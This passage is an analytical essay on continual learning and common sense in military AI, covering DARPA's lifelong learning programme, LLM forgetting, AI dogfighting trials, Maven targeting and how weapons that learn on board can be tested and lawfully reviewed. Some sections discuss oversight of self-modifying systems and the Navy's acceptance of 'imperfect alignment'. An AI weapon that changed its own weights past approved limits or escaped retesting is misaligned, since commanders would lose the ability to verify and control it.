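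*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calculates F from a sample of the old training data. For each example, it measures how sharply the model's output responds to each weight and squares the result, then averages the squares over the sample. On the paper's image task, 200 examples were enough. Once F is calculated, the old data can be discarded.

A model with two weights shows what the springs do. After training on task A, both weights equal 1. Error on A is ½ΣFᵢ(θᵢ − 1)², so it starts at 0 and depends heavily on the first weight (F₁ = 10) and hardly at all on the second (F₂ = 0.1). Task B needs the two weights to add up to 4, and its error is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)².

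Plain training moves both weights to 2, which solves B perfectly but raises the error on A to 5.05. With the penalty and λ = 1, training stops at about θ₁ = 1.02 and θ₂ = 2.89, where the error is 0.01 on B and 0.18 on A. This solution leaves the important weight almost unchanged. If both springs have the same stiffness (5.05, the average), the error rises to 1.25 on B and 0.99 on A.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They trained it to read handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order for each task. Plain training lost the old tasks, and a penalty that held all weights equally left too little freedom to learn new ones. Elastic weight consolidation managed both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, with a maximum score of one point per game for human-level play. The total stayed below one without elastic weight consolidation,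 but with it the agents learned to play several games. However, the method protected a game only after 20 million frames of play, which is more data than a drone crew would have just after losing two aircraft to decoys.

The other common remedy gives each task its own weights. Engineers freeze the old weights and add a small module for the new task, so learning the new task cannot damage the old ones. Many companies now adapt large models this way using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. However, the total size grows with every task, and something has to choose the right module, for example by recognizing whether a field is in summer or winter. In the Atari experiments, a separate component identified the game on the screen, and the agent did nearly as well as when it was told which game it was playing. That is easier with games,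 which look very different from one another, than with conditions such as autumn mud and a thaw, which look similar.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds another family of methods, which change the direction of each training step so that it interferes less with earlier tasks. Practical systems often combine several families.

### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme

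DARPA announced the programme, known as L2M, in March 2017. Hava Siegelmann, its first manager, said in DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) that taking a system out of service to retrain it for each new situation was "just not scalable". The four-year plan had two technical areas. Teams in one built learning systems, and teams in the other studied how animals learn for principles that engineers could copy.

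Safety was a requirement from the start. Systems were to improve only within predetermined limits that they could not override, and the teams building them had to develop ways to monitor them, restrict how far they could adapt, and intervene. Siegelmann's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* lists safety and monitoring among five core capabilities. The others are continual learning, adaptation to new tasks, perception guided by the mission, and "selective plasticity", which includes knowing when to learn. One of her examples was a car that gets better on snowy roads each time it drives on them.

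The programme's teams drew on different areas of biology. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) describes a team at Irvine that would study how the brain divides memory between the hippocampus and the cortex, and one at Tufts that would study how salamanders regenerate, to build robots that change their own structure. By 2019 the programme supported 30 groups. According to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), a team at the University of Southern California built a robotic limb, pulled by artificial tendons, that taught itself a walking task after five minutes of random movement. The limb learned impressively quickly, but it learned only one skill, so the result is little evidence about forgetting.

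The later phase tested whole systems. Five teams each worked in a simulated world, and each system went through a sequence of tasks and variants of tasks without knowing the order in advance. Baker and colleagues scored them on five measures:

1. Performance maintenance compares later scores on a task with the score just after learning it. Below zero means forgetting.
2. Forward transfer measures the head start that one task gives on a new one.
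3. Backward transfer measures what a new task does to an old one.
4. Relative performance compares the system with a specialist, a model trained on that task alone.
5. Sample efficiency compares how fast the two learn.

On the last four measures, a score above 1 passes. The table gives average scores for one version of each team's system.

| Team and simulated task | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Relative performance |
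|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania: find objects in a home | 4.4 | 3.11 | 0.88 |
| Teledyne: recognize vehicles and road equipment from a drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.03 |
| HRL: drive a car or motorcycle in traffic | −0.24 | 10.02 | 2.49 |
| Argonne National Laboratory: explore a game-like world | −4 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| SRI International: fight and gather in StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.17 |

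The forward transfer scores of 10 and more are probably inflated partly by division by very small numbers, since Baker and colleagues report that some starting scores were close to zero. The results behind the averages also vary widely. Pennsylvania's average of 4.4 has a standard deviation of 11.3, so it isn't good evidence that the system kept its skills. It is still far above the −60.1 of the team's first version, which used a different learning method.

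Across 18 versions and experiments, the systems met the threshold on 52 of 90 measurements, according to the paper's text. (A table caption in the same paper gives 45 of 85, but five measurements for each of the 18 makes 90.) They met the threshold for forward transfer in 13 of the 18 and for performance maintenance in only 3. So the programme did better at helping machines build on what they knew than at preventing them from forgetting it, which was the problem it had set out to solve. The standard was harsh, because any forgetting counted as failure, even a loss like HRL's −0.24, which was not catastrophic.

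One of HRL's experiments shows how hard it is to balance stability and plasticity. HRL used a penalty of the same family as elastic weight consolidation and cut its stiffness to a tenth. Performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26 (p = 0.055, just short of the usual threshold), although a less stiff penalty would be expected to cause more forgetting. Performance relative to a specialist rose by about 30 per cent, while sample efficiency fell by half. HRL's explanation is that the tasks came in short, interleaved blocks, and the stiffer penalty had preserved half-learned skills that interfered with later practice. The best stiffness therefore depends on how often conditions recur, which a system in the field cannot know beforehand.

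The teams also tried to measure how quickly a system recovers an old skill when an old task returns, but they gave up because the scores were noisy and some systems never recovered the skill.

None of the five measures tests whether a system stayed within its safety limits. The programme asked for such limits, and HRL included components for safe adaptation, but Baker and colleagues do not report how well they worked. All five domains were simulations. Teledyne reported a more practical result in its 2021 slides. Its method sorted 27 kinds of recyclable waste with 88.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.0 per cent for a standard classifier. Teledyne was also testing its object recognizer on a small military drone. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

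The clearest evidence that continual learning is useful comes from manufacturing. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch's maintenance records, in which 25 product configurations appeared one after another. The machines produced too much sensor data to keep, and models that learned a new configuration tended to forget the earlier ones. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. The main reason to be careful about applying this figure to war is that an enemy may try to fool the model, which nobody at Bosch was doing.

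### Large models in 2025 and 2026

L2M ended as large language models were coming to dominate the field, and they brought the problem back at a new scale. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, and chatbots that seem to remember their users usually do so by keeping notes in a database.

Both large and small models forget. Hou and colleagues cite experiments on models of 1 to 7 billion weights in which the bigger models forgot more. Training on a series of new tasks also weakened the models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions. But part of the loss was "spurious forgetting", meaning that the models still had the knowledge and had stopped using it properly.

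Other results are more encouraging. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) took six models and continued their original training on text written after their knowledge cutoffs. The models learned newer facts, and five of the six also got better at questions about the older period. According to the paper, successive snapshots of the Web overlap heavily, so the new text may have replayed older material without anyone arranging it. An army that trains a model on a new enemy's vehicles would have to include older material deliberately to get the same effect.

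Teaching a model single facts is harder. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote facts into a model's weights one after another. Models could easily recite a fact they had just learned but had more trouble using it to answer a new question. Varied examples helped more than repetition, and models forgot more when the updates were larger.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* has the broadest comparison. Its authors, mostly at Berkeley, ran eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and no method won everywhere:

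- On three unrelated tasks in a row, only a method that pulls the model towards its own earlier answers, called self-distillation, finished with all three scores at or above where they had started.
- On facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, self-distillation failed. Its accuracy on facts that had not changed fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, did best among the methods that change weights, with a modest average gain of 1.6 points.
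- On predicting whether a share price would rise after a company's annual report, where the signal is faint, reinforcement learning got worse and self-distillation improved slightly on future years.

The paper aptly calls the failure on Wikipedia "catastrophic memorizing", since a system can retain old knowledge when it should update it. Both problems arise in war. A painted truck requires a system to change one belief and leave the rest alone, and feedback is often as noisy as a share price because a crew may never find out whether the truck it hit was real.

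Researchers are also trying new designs, such as Google's Nested Learning, which gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, a little like the fast-learning hippocampus and the slow-learning cortex. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the model built on it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial system. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that its makers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

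In November 2026 a preprint described a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own weights without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best result was a rise from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on mathematics problems. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. No one seems to have replicated the work yet. The result is remarkable, but lifelong learning would require each improvement to build on the last.

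### Whether notes can replace changing weights

Some researchers think all this effort is unnecessary because a frozen model with a long context and good notes will do the same job. This is one answer to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose essay set off much of the debate in 2025, and who called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for general AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that the problem might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The published tests from 2026 don't show one.

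*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates "for most practical purposes". According to the essay, a day's work yields very little useful training data, so training on it usually causes forgetting or changes almost nothing. A written note takes effect at once without causing forgetting, and a person can read it and delete it. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* adds that the amount of text a model can take in has been growing about thirtyfold a year.

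*Learning on the Job* (2026) provides experimental support. In its experiments, a frozen model saved the outcomes of its tasks, with any later corrections, in an external memory. With this memory, one model, Mistral Large, succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed reference library. The method also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

On the opposing side, *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, also on LessWrong, compares today's models to a patient with amnesia, because they lose whatever they work out in a conversation when it ends. Notes preserve only what a person or a program wrote down. Conversations are also limited in length. Transformer equates two million tokens (the word fragments that models read) with about 25 novels, and a headquarters model that took in one novel's worth of reports a day would reach that length in less than a month.

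A bigger worry is that notes can get worse over time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) favours memory over changing weights, but lists the ways memory fails: searches return the wrong records, errors accumulate in the store, and lessons from one kind of task hurt performance on another. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a benchmark on which keeping the recent history in the model's context beat several purpose-built memory systems. It also cites an experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote and condensed its own notes. The notes helped at first, but became less useful until the model performed worse than it did without them.

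The Berkeley tests support the same conclusion. One of the eight methods, GEPA, leaves the weights unchanged and rewrites the model's written instructions after each task. Its score on financial questions rose by almost 40 per cent, then fell nearly to where it started after the model moved on to biology. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore affect any store of limited size that a system keeps rewriting, not just weights. Old instructions are far easier to save and restore than old weights, however.

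Systems for office work will probably combine the two approaches. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared changing a model's context with changing its weights and concluded that training can improve how a model uses its stored experience. A staff assistant that reads reports could learn a lot from notes alone, since most of what it needs to know is already in words.

A small drone is a harder case because its image classifier accepts only pictures, so it can't use a note saying that the enemy has begun painting white stripes on its trucks. The classifier needs new weights, whether they are trained on board or sent from elsewhere. A larger model that accepts both words and pictures could use the note, if it can already recognize a truck under the paint and the drone can carry the computer the model needs.

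## What the two abilities would change in the field

Part of the argument for racing is that common sense and lifelong learning help in battle, and the evidence for this varies by military job. Lone drones, fighter aircraft, target lists and shipping schedules go wrong in different ways, and some failures are harder to detect than others. A learning system could learn less from the ones that are harder to detect.

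### Drones and robots without an operator

Drone crews in Ukraine get around jamming in two ways. Some steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind it, which radio jamming cannot affect. Others put recognition software on board, as Russia has probably done with the V2U, but lose the operator's common sense.

Common sense on board would fill that gap. Engineers can't train a drone in advance for every trick, but a drone with common sense that came upon the plywood convoy could circle once more, look for heat or footprints, and fly on. The systems that judge physical scenes well in 2026, such as Gemini 4 Argon, run in data centres and are too large for the computer a small drone carries.

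Learning during use would be worth more to a machine that stays away for weeks, such as a ground robot holding a trench or an undersea drone, than to a drone that destroys itself within minutes. When a drone of the second kind fails, its crew can load new weights into the next one from a laptop the following morning, if somebody recorded the failure.

Warships have the same problem on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the US Navy plans to run large language models aboard its ships and with Marine units ashore, and wants them to keep working when an enemy cuts communications. John Babick, in an article listed on CIMSEC's *Future Tech* page, says a destroyer's second-in-command should ask whether the AI will work when the satellite link drops, whether sailors will trust it enough to use it but not so much that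 they stop thinking, and whether losing it in a hard fight will expose a weakness that nobody trained for. Better learning would not settle the last question, since a crew is likely to rely more on a system that keeps improving.

People usually cite the speed of the contest in Ukraine as evidence that adaptation decides drone warfare. Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025) reports that Stuart Wagner, then the chief data and AI officer of the US Department of the Navy, put the cycle of measure and countermeasure there at "sub-24 hours". For instance, one side fields a new way to get drones through jamming, and within a day the other has analysed it, developed a countermeasure and sent it out, usually as an overnight software update.

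Wagner offered no data and was arguing for a faster process in his own service. His figure is plausible for software changes, such as new radio frequencies or classifier weights, but an overnight update can't add a different antenna or a thermal camera. In 2022, a round of retraining for Maven took a night, but its early difficulties lasted about three months. A day is probably close to the fastest that either side manages, and the typical response takes longer.

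### Air combat

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme with dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft in sight of each other, to find out whether pilots could come to trust an AI agent. Before any aircraft flew, the agency ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in simulation. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the arena and its practice opponents. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, entered agents in events that ran from November 2019 to a public final in August 2020.

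The fights had simple rules. Each agent flew a simulated F-16, reading the state of both aircraft and moving the controls 50 times a second. It did damage whenever its opponent lay between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead, inside a cone two degrees wide. At a distance of d feet the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

so it was greatest at 500 feet and fell to nothing at 3,000. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. After five minutes the fight was a draw.

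Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how the Lockheed Martin team trained the agent that came second. The team used reinforcement learning to train three specialists, one to stay behind an opponent's tail and two to shoot. The two shooters differed in how much risk they took. Another network learned to choose among the three specialists ten times a second. Each specialist trained for up to a month against about thirty opponents and versions of the agent itself.

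Lockheed Martin's agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. The agent that won the trials, built by a small company called Heron Systems, also beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL. It often won by flying straight at its opponent and shooting, which fighter pilots seldom do.

The conditions favoured the software. The human pilots wore virtual-reality headsets, while the agents received the exact position, speed and attitude of the enemy aircraft, without sensor noise. The agents had also not yet learned the safety rules of real flying, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet (Defense News, 2024). Pope and colleagues also found that the software was brittle. The same network gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on two types of graphics chip. At 50 decisions a second,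 the differences added up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

AI agents then flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. The first flights, in December 2022, showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major issues, DARPA (2023) reported. In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks in mock combat with a crewed F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots did not have to take over on any of the 21 test flights, according to Defense News.

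Officials declined to say how often the AI won. The flights are therefore good evidence that an agent can dogfight safely under supervision, but no evidence that it fights better than a pilot in a real aircraft. The Air Force would not dispute this. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) quotes the school's chief test pilot, who calls dogfighting "the problem to solve" on the way to testing AI in the air at all.

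The programme adapted quickly, but its engineers made the changes. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning. Over the 21 flights, they changed more than 100,000 lines of software. The agents learned from experience through scheduled retraining, and the published accounts describe no learning during flight.

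Later tests removed some of the artificial help. In April 2026 an agent aboard the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that such tests had typically relied on simulated sensor data and a target might exist only as a file. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't include the number of attempts. Steering into position behind a target is also easier than fighting one. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes parallel tests in which the school tried out rules that stop an agent from breaking limits set by its users.

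By July 2026 an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The next step is combat beyond visual range, where DARPA's programme manager says "many hard questions remain" about how well the agents perform and how far to trust them (DARPA, 2026).

A dogfight requires little common sense. The simulated one had two aircraft, no clouds and no doubt about who the enemy was, and the rest depended on the laws of flight. Fights at long range are more like the plywood convoy, because a pilot has to work out what the other side intends from a few uncertain marks on a screen. A lone aircraft that flies slowly towards him and turns away just out of range may be lost, or it may be bait. An agent would need some intuitive psychology to tell the difference, however precisely it flew. It could also gain from learning, but mainly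 between flights, because sorties last only hours and engineers can go through the recordings once the aircraft returns to base.

### Target analysis and the Iran war

The US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Operation Epic Fury, was the first large American war since language models became good. An official has described on the record how one US command used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, during the campaign. The platform combines satellite images, radar, ship trackers, flight paths and secret intelligence in one interface, and uses detection models to pick out possible targets (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

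The evidence about Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, is much thinner. The Decoder states in one sentence that the US military "reportedly" used it for target analysis and strike planning, with no details of what the model did or how well. That is enough to take the use seriously, but not to credit Claude with any result. (The government has shut Anthropic out of its systems in a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.)

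Speed is the obvious attraction, but checking for errors can use up the time saved. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, against 84 per cent for soldiers. At those rates, if each labelled 1,000 vehicles a day, the software would get about 400 wrong and soldiers 160. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 1,000 labels would need almost 17 hours to check them. Today's software is probably better, but the same calculation applies. Faster labelling helps only if the checking keeps up, and people in a hurry are tempted to check less.

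Common sense would help with a different error, in which the software recognises the object correctly but misjudges what it means. For example, a five-year-old database entry might mark a building as a barracks, while recent photographs show swings in the yard. Anyone who saw both would stop, and a good model of 2026 probably would too if somebody showed it both together, but often nobody does. Halton and Reiffen, two writers on naval intelligence, complain in *Leading the Digital Fight* that critical information sits in separate databases, and that dozens of analysts spend countless hours on slides and outdated search tools. Connecting the databases would expose many such contradictions to a person or machine looking for them.

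Learning is hardest in targeting because the feedback is poor. A simulated dogfight has a clear winner, but after an air strike the evidence may be a grainy picture of a collapsed roof, and it may take months to find out whether the right people were under it. A system could instead learn from analysts by treating each target they approve as a correct answer. But analysts who are short of time approve most of what they see, so a system trained on their approvals would become more confident without becoming more accurate, even if no enemy interfered.

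### Planning and logistics

Transportation Command, which moves US troops and cargo around the world, gave Vincent the most detailed account so far of AI in the Iran war. When the campaign began, the command moved data scientists and engineers from another building onto its operations centre floor. Officers brought them problems, and they had 24 hours to deliver a first working version of a tool. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said the specialists produced roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks.

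One of the tools summarised incoming State Department cables that affected the command, for example when a government restricted flights over its territory. Another gave the commander a morning count of the aircraft and shipments that had moved in the past day and how many were late. Samuelson said the summary took about 15 seconds, where a team of four or five people had needed hours. Some of the prototypes are still in use.

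All these figures come from the command, and they measure speed rather than accuracy or any effect on the war. The underlying claim is modest and easy to believe, since language models and databases are good at counting and summarising. The Decoder mentions a bolder figure, from a Navy program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Without a comparison of the plans, it is hard to know whether the software did the same job 960 times faster or did a smaller one.

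In February 2026, the month the war began, the head of the US Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, told a conference that he was "not satisfied with where we are in the AI journey". FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reports that the Navy was still piloting AI tools to forecast maintenance, support decisions and track ships, and had not fully integrated AI into its training cycles or equipment status reports.

Halton and Reiffen open their article by explaining this with a passage from a book by two economists. The economists found that firms which bought new technology and changed nothing else usually saw barely detectable gains in productivity, while firms that also spent similar sums on new ways of working and on training could double their productivity or more. Transportation Command fits this pattern. It already had Maven before the war, and the seating plan was what changed in February.

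A planning system with common sense would catch a schedule that meets every written condition and still makes no sense, such as one that sends winter clothing by fast aircraft and blood by slow ship. Learning has its best chance in logistics, because hundreds of shipments a day either arrive on time or don't, and the enemy controls only part of the outcome. These conditions resemble those in the Bosch maintenance data, where continual learning cut costs substantially. The system could store much of what it learns as notes, such as a warning that a certain port is always slow on Fridays.

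### The Navy's strategy and "mean time to effect"

In July 2026 the US Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, published a plan to speed up adaptation throughout the department. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) describes the seven-page *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, signed by Acting Secretary Hung Cao. In the foreword, Cao states that US naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that year and were in the most compressed period of learning at sea in recent memory. The passages that DefenseScoop quotes do not attribute any of those interceptions to AI.

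The strategy's central idea is the Bits2Effects Cycle, a five-stage path from raw data to a change in how the Navy fights. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* lists the stages, and a year earlier Wagner had described what was slowing most of them. The table adds an invented number of days for each stage, using the example of a destroyer that meets a drone flying lower than any previous one.

| Stage | The Navy's aim | The obstacle Wagner described in 2025 | Days (invented) |
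|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Capture sensor data automatically | Aircraft record over the data from the last flight | 1 |
| Transport | Move data to processing hubs, even over poor links | Flying a hard drive home is often faster than transmitting | 4 |
| Classify | Automate security markings and access | Rules conflict, so officials mark everything as secret | 3 |
| Develop | Give engineers AI tools and computing power | Approval of new software can take months | 2 |
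| Test and use | Send crews updates or new tactics, and feed results back | – | 2 |

Each stage depends on the one before, so the Navy can use the cycle to find where an answer is delayed, as MeriTalk explains. In the example, the answer takes 12 days even though the engineers already have approved tools. If an AI system wrote the new software instantly, the total would fall only to 10 days, whereas cutting transport and classification from 7 days to 1 would reduce it to 6.

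The strategy's main measure of progress is mean time to effect, which The Decoder defines as the time from the capture of new data until they produce a concrete military response or adaptation. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, hopes to shrink the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to "infinitesimally small numbers". John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the idea of that loop from dogfights over Korea.

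Mean time to effect is a sensible measure, but it has three weaknesses as a target. The clock starts when somebody captures the data, so if an aircrew records over the data first, the lesson never enters the average. An average also hides the worst cases. If nine answers take one day each and the tenth takes 91, the mean is ten days, but a competent enemy will keep using the method that took 91 days to answer. The measure also counts a bad answer the same as a good one, so a unit could improve its score by sending out hasty updates that change little or do harm.

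The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) lists six goals, from better data to a better-trained workforce. According to DefenseScoop, the Navy is due to set up an AI War Council by the end of December 2026 to choose priorities and approve in advance the changes to data-sharing and deployment rules that a war would require. An automated system for security classification is due by the end of March 2027. The strategy also adopts the judgement in the Pentagon's wider AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

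### A simple model of the adaptation cycle

Whether speed is worth that much depends on how often the enemy changes and how bad the gap is each time. Suppose an enemy changes his method every T days, that each change makes a system useless, and that the answer takes t days to arrive. In each period the system works for T − t days, which is a share of

1 − t/T

of the time. (If t is longer than T, the system never works.) With T = 30 and t = 12, as in the destroyer example, the share is 60 per cent. Halving t to 6 raises it to 80 per cent. The strategy's own prediction, that over a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy", extends this reasoning to a whole conflict.

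Every part of the model is too simple, and each correction teaches something.

Few systems become useless. If a system scores p in normal conditions and only q after a change, its average is

p − (p − q) × t/T.

The Maven figures of 60 per cent normally and 30 per cent in snow serve here only as an illustration. With t = 12, the average is 48 per cent. Lifelong learning shortens t, and halving it raises the average to 54 per cent. Common sense reduces the drop in snow. If t stays at 12 but the drop is halved, the system falls to 45 per cent instead of 30, and the average is again 54. The average loss is proportional to t multiplied by the drop, so both improvements together raise the average to 57 per cent.

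The enemy also has reasons to change sooner. An army with a working method keeps it until the other side finds the answer. Suppose it then needs d days to find the next one, so that T = t + d. The share of time that the system works becomes

d / (t + d).

With d = 18, this gives 60 per cent for t = 12, as before. But halving t now gives 18/24, or 75 per cent, because answering faster also brings the next change forward. If the enemy then halves his own time to 9 days, the share returns to 9/15, or 60 per cent, although both sides are working twice as fast. Only the ratio of the two speeds matters, so any advantage from faster learning lasts only until the rival catches up.

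Rivals may catch up by learning from each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by demonstrating and spreading what works. They say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge through a network. If they are right, an answer found by one of these states will shorten d for the others.

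Some lessons are false, and an enemy can plant them. After the strike on the plywood convoy, suppose that the drones learn to ignore trucks without tracks. The enemy notices, and his drivers begin to sweep away the tracks behind real trucks. If a fraction f of the answers are wrong in this way, and a wrong answer leaves the system useless until the next change, the share becomes

(1 − f) × (1 − t/T).

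With T = 30 and t = 6, the gain from halving t disappears when f reaches 25 per cent, since 0.75 × 0.80 is 0.60. A check that takes two more days but reduces f from 25 to 5 per cent would raise the share to about 70 per cent. In preferring speed over caution, the Navy is therefore assuming that hurried answers will seldom be wrong. That assumption may well be right for a new radio frequency, which a crew can test in minutes, but it is much riskier for a system that decides what counts as a truck.

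The enemy may also return to old methods. If a third of his changes are to something he has tried before, a system that retains its old answers can deal with those at once, and at t = 12 it works about 73 per cent of the time instead of 60. A system that suffers catastrophic forgetting may need the full 12 days to relearn an answer it had before.

### How much of the gain needs machines that learn

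The fastest adaptations for which there is evidence all relied on people. Engineers retrained the X-62A's agents overnight. Specialists at Transportation Command delivered a first version of a tool within a day. The countermeasures in Ukraine, if Wagner was right, went out as overnight software updates. So an organisation with good engineers, good data and permission to act can reduce t to about one day with today's methods, at least for some problems.

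In the simple model, if the enemy changes every 30 days (T = 30), cutting the time people need to adapt the system from 12 days to one raises the share of time it works from 60 to 97 per cent. A machine that learned instantly on its own could add only the last 3 points. If the enemy changed every two days, the same machine would add 50 points, because people who need a day to adapt it would be behind half the time. Learning on board is therefore worth most against an enemy who changes within days or hours. It also helps when a machine cannot reach its base, or when a war has more local variations than the engineers can handle, such as tractors and tricks that differ from valley to valley. None of the tests described here measured any of these situations.

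Common sense is harder to replace with people and software updates than lifelong learning is, because a system needs it before anyone has a lesson to send. A jammed drone above a convoy of plywood decoys can't get help from people or updates for the rest of its flight. The case for building common sense into the machine is weaker in planning and target analysis, because a person with common sense is at the desk and could check, given time and the right databases.

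The Navy's plans reflect this division of labour. It wants to double its number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers by September 2029. It would have less need for these specialists if it expected its machines to do most of their own learning soon.

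## Whether a weapon that keeps learning can be tested and lawful

Engineers who retrain a model at headquarters can test the new version before it reaches a weapon. If a weapon learned on board, its model would change without that test. Armed forces approve a weapon because it did well in tests, but those tests were run on the weights it had at the time, and learning changes the weights.

Suppose a general wants 95 per cent confidence that a drone mistakes a bus for a military truck less than once in 1,000 sightings. If the true rate of mistakes is p, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n test sightings is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, this chance falls to 5 per cent at about n = 3,000, so the drone must get through about 3,000 sightings of buses without a mistake. If it adjusts its weights that night, the test result applies only to the version before the change.

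Some test evidence still applies after a weapon learns, since a small change to the weights will leave most answers as they were. But nobody can tell from the size of a change which answers it affects. Differences of one part in a million sometimes made Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent lose fights it would otherwise have won.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2012 text said "human operator" and that the revision drops "human" but defines an operator as a person. The definition does not depend on whether the weapon learns, so it covers a drone with frozen weights that picks its own trucks but not one that learns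 every night and attacks only what a person has selected.

DoD Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". A weapon must also be shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions, according to the extract in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Breaking Defense reports that senior officials review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive either review if there is an urgent military need.

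The enclosure on testing in the Department of Defense's original directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), requires a system to be tested again after any change made since its initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. For software, this includes a regression test, which repeats old tests on the new version. The 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged, according to the Pentagon release in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

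That rule suits changes that people make on purpose, because somebody knows there is a new version and can hold it back until the tests are done. Applying it to a weapon that learns on board depends on what counts as "the system". If the system is the weights, the weapon has to be retested after every flight on which it learned something. If the system is the learning procedure, testers could approve that once and treat the weights as a temporary condition, like the fuel level. The second reading is more convenient, but it requires far more testing, because the tests have to cover whatever the procedure could turn the weapon into, given any experience that the war or the enemy might supply. No test used in DARPA's lifelong learning programme came close to covering that range.

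Practice is moving towards fewer repeat reviews. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a memo to speed up the fielding of weapons against drones, in keeping with the Pentagon's view that slowness is the greater risk. According to the release, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and officials may grant interim approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The release does not define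 a material change. A new antenna would presumably count, but it is harder to say whether weights the system learned overnight would. Finding out whether they create a new risk requires some of the testing that the memo is meant to avoid.

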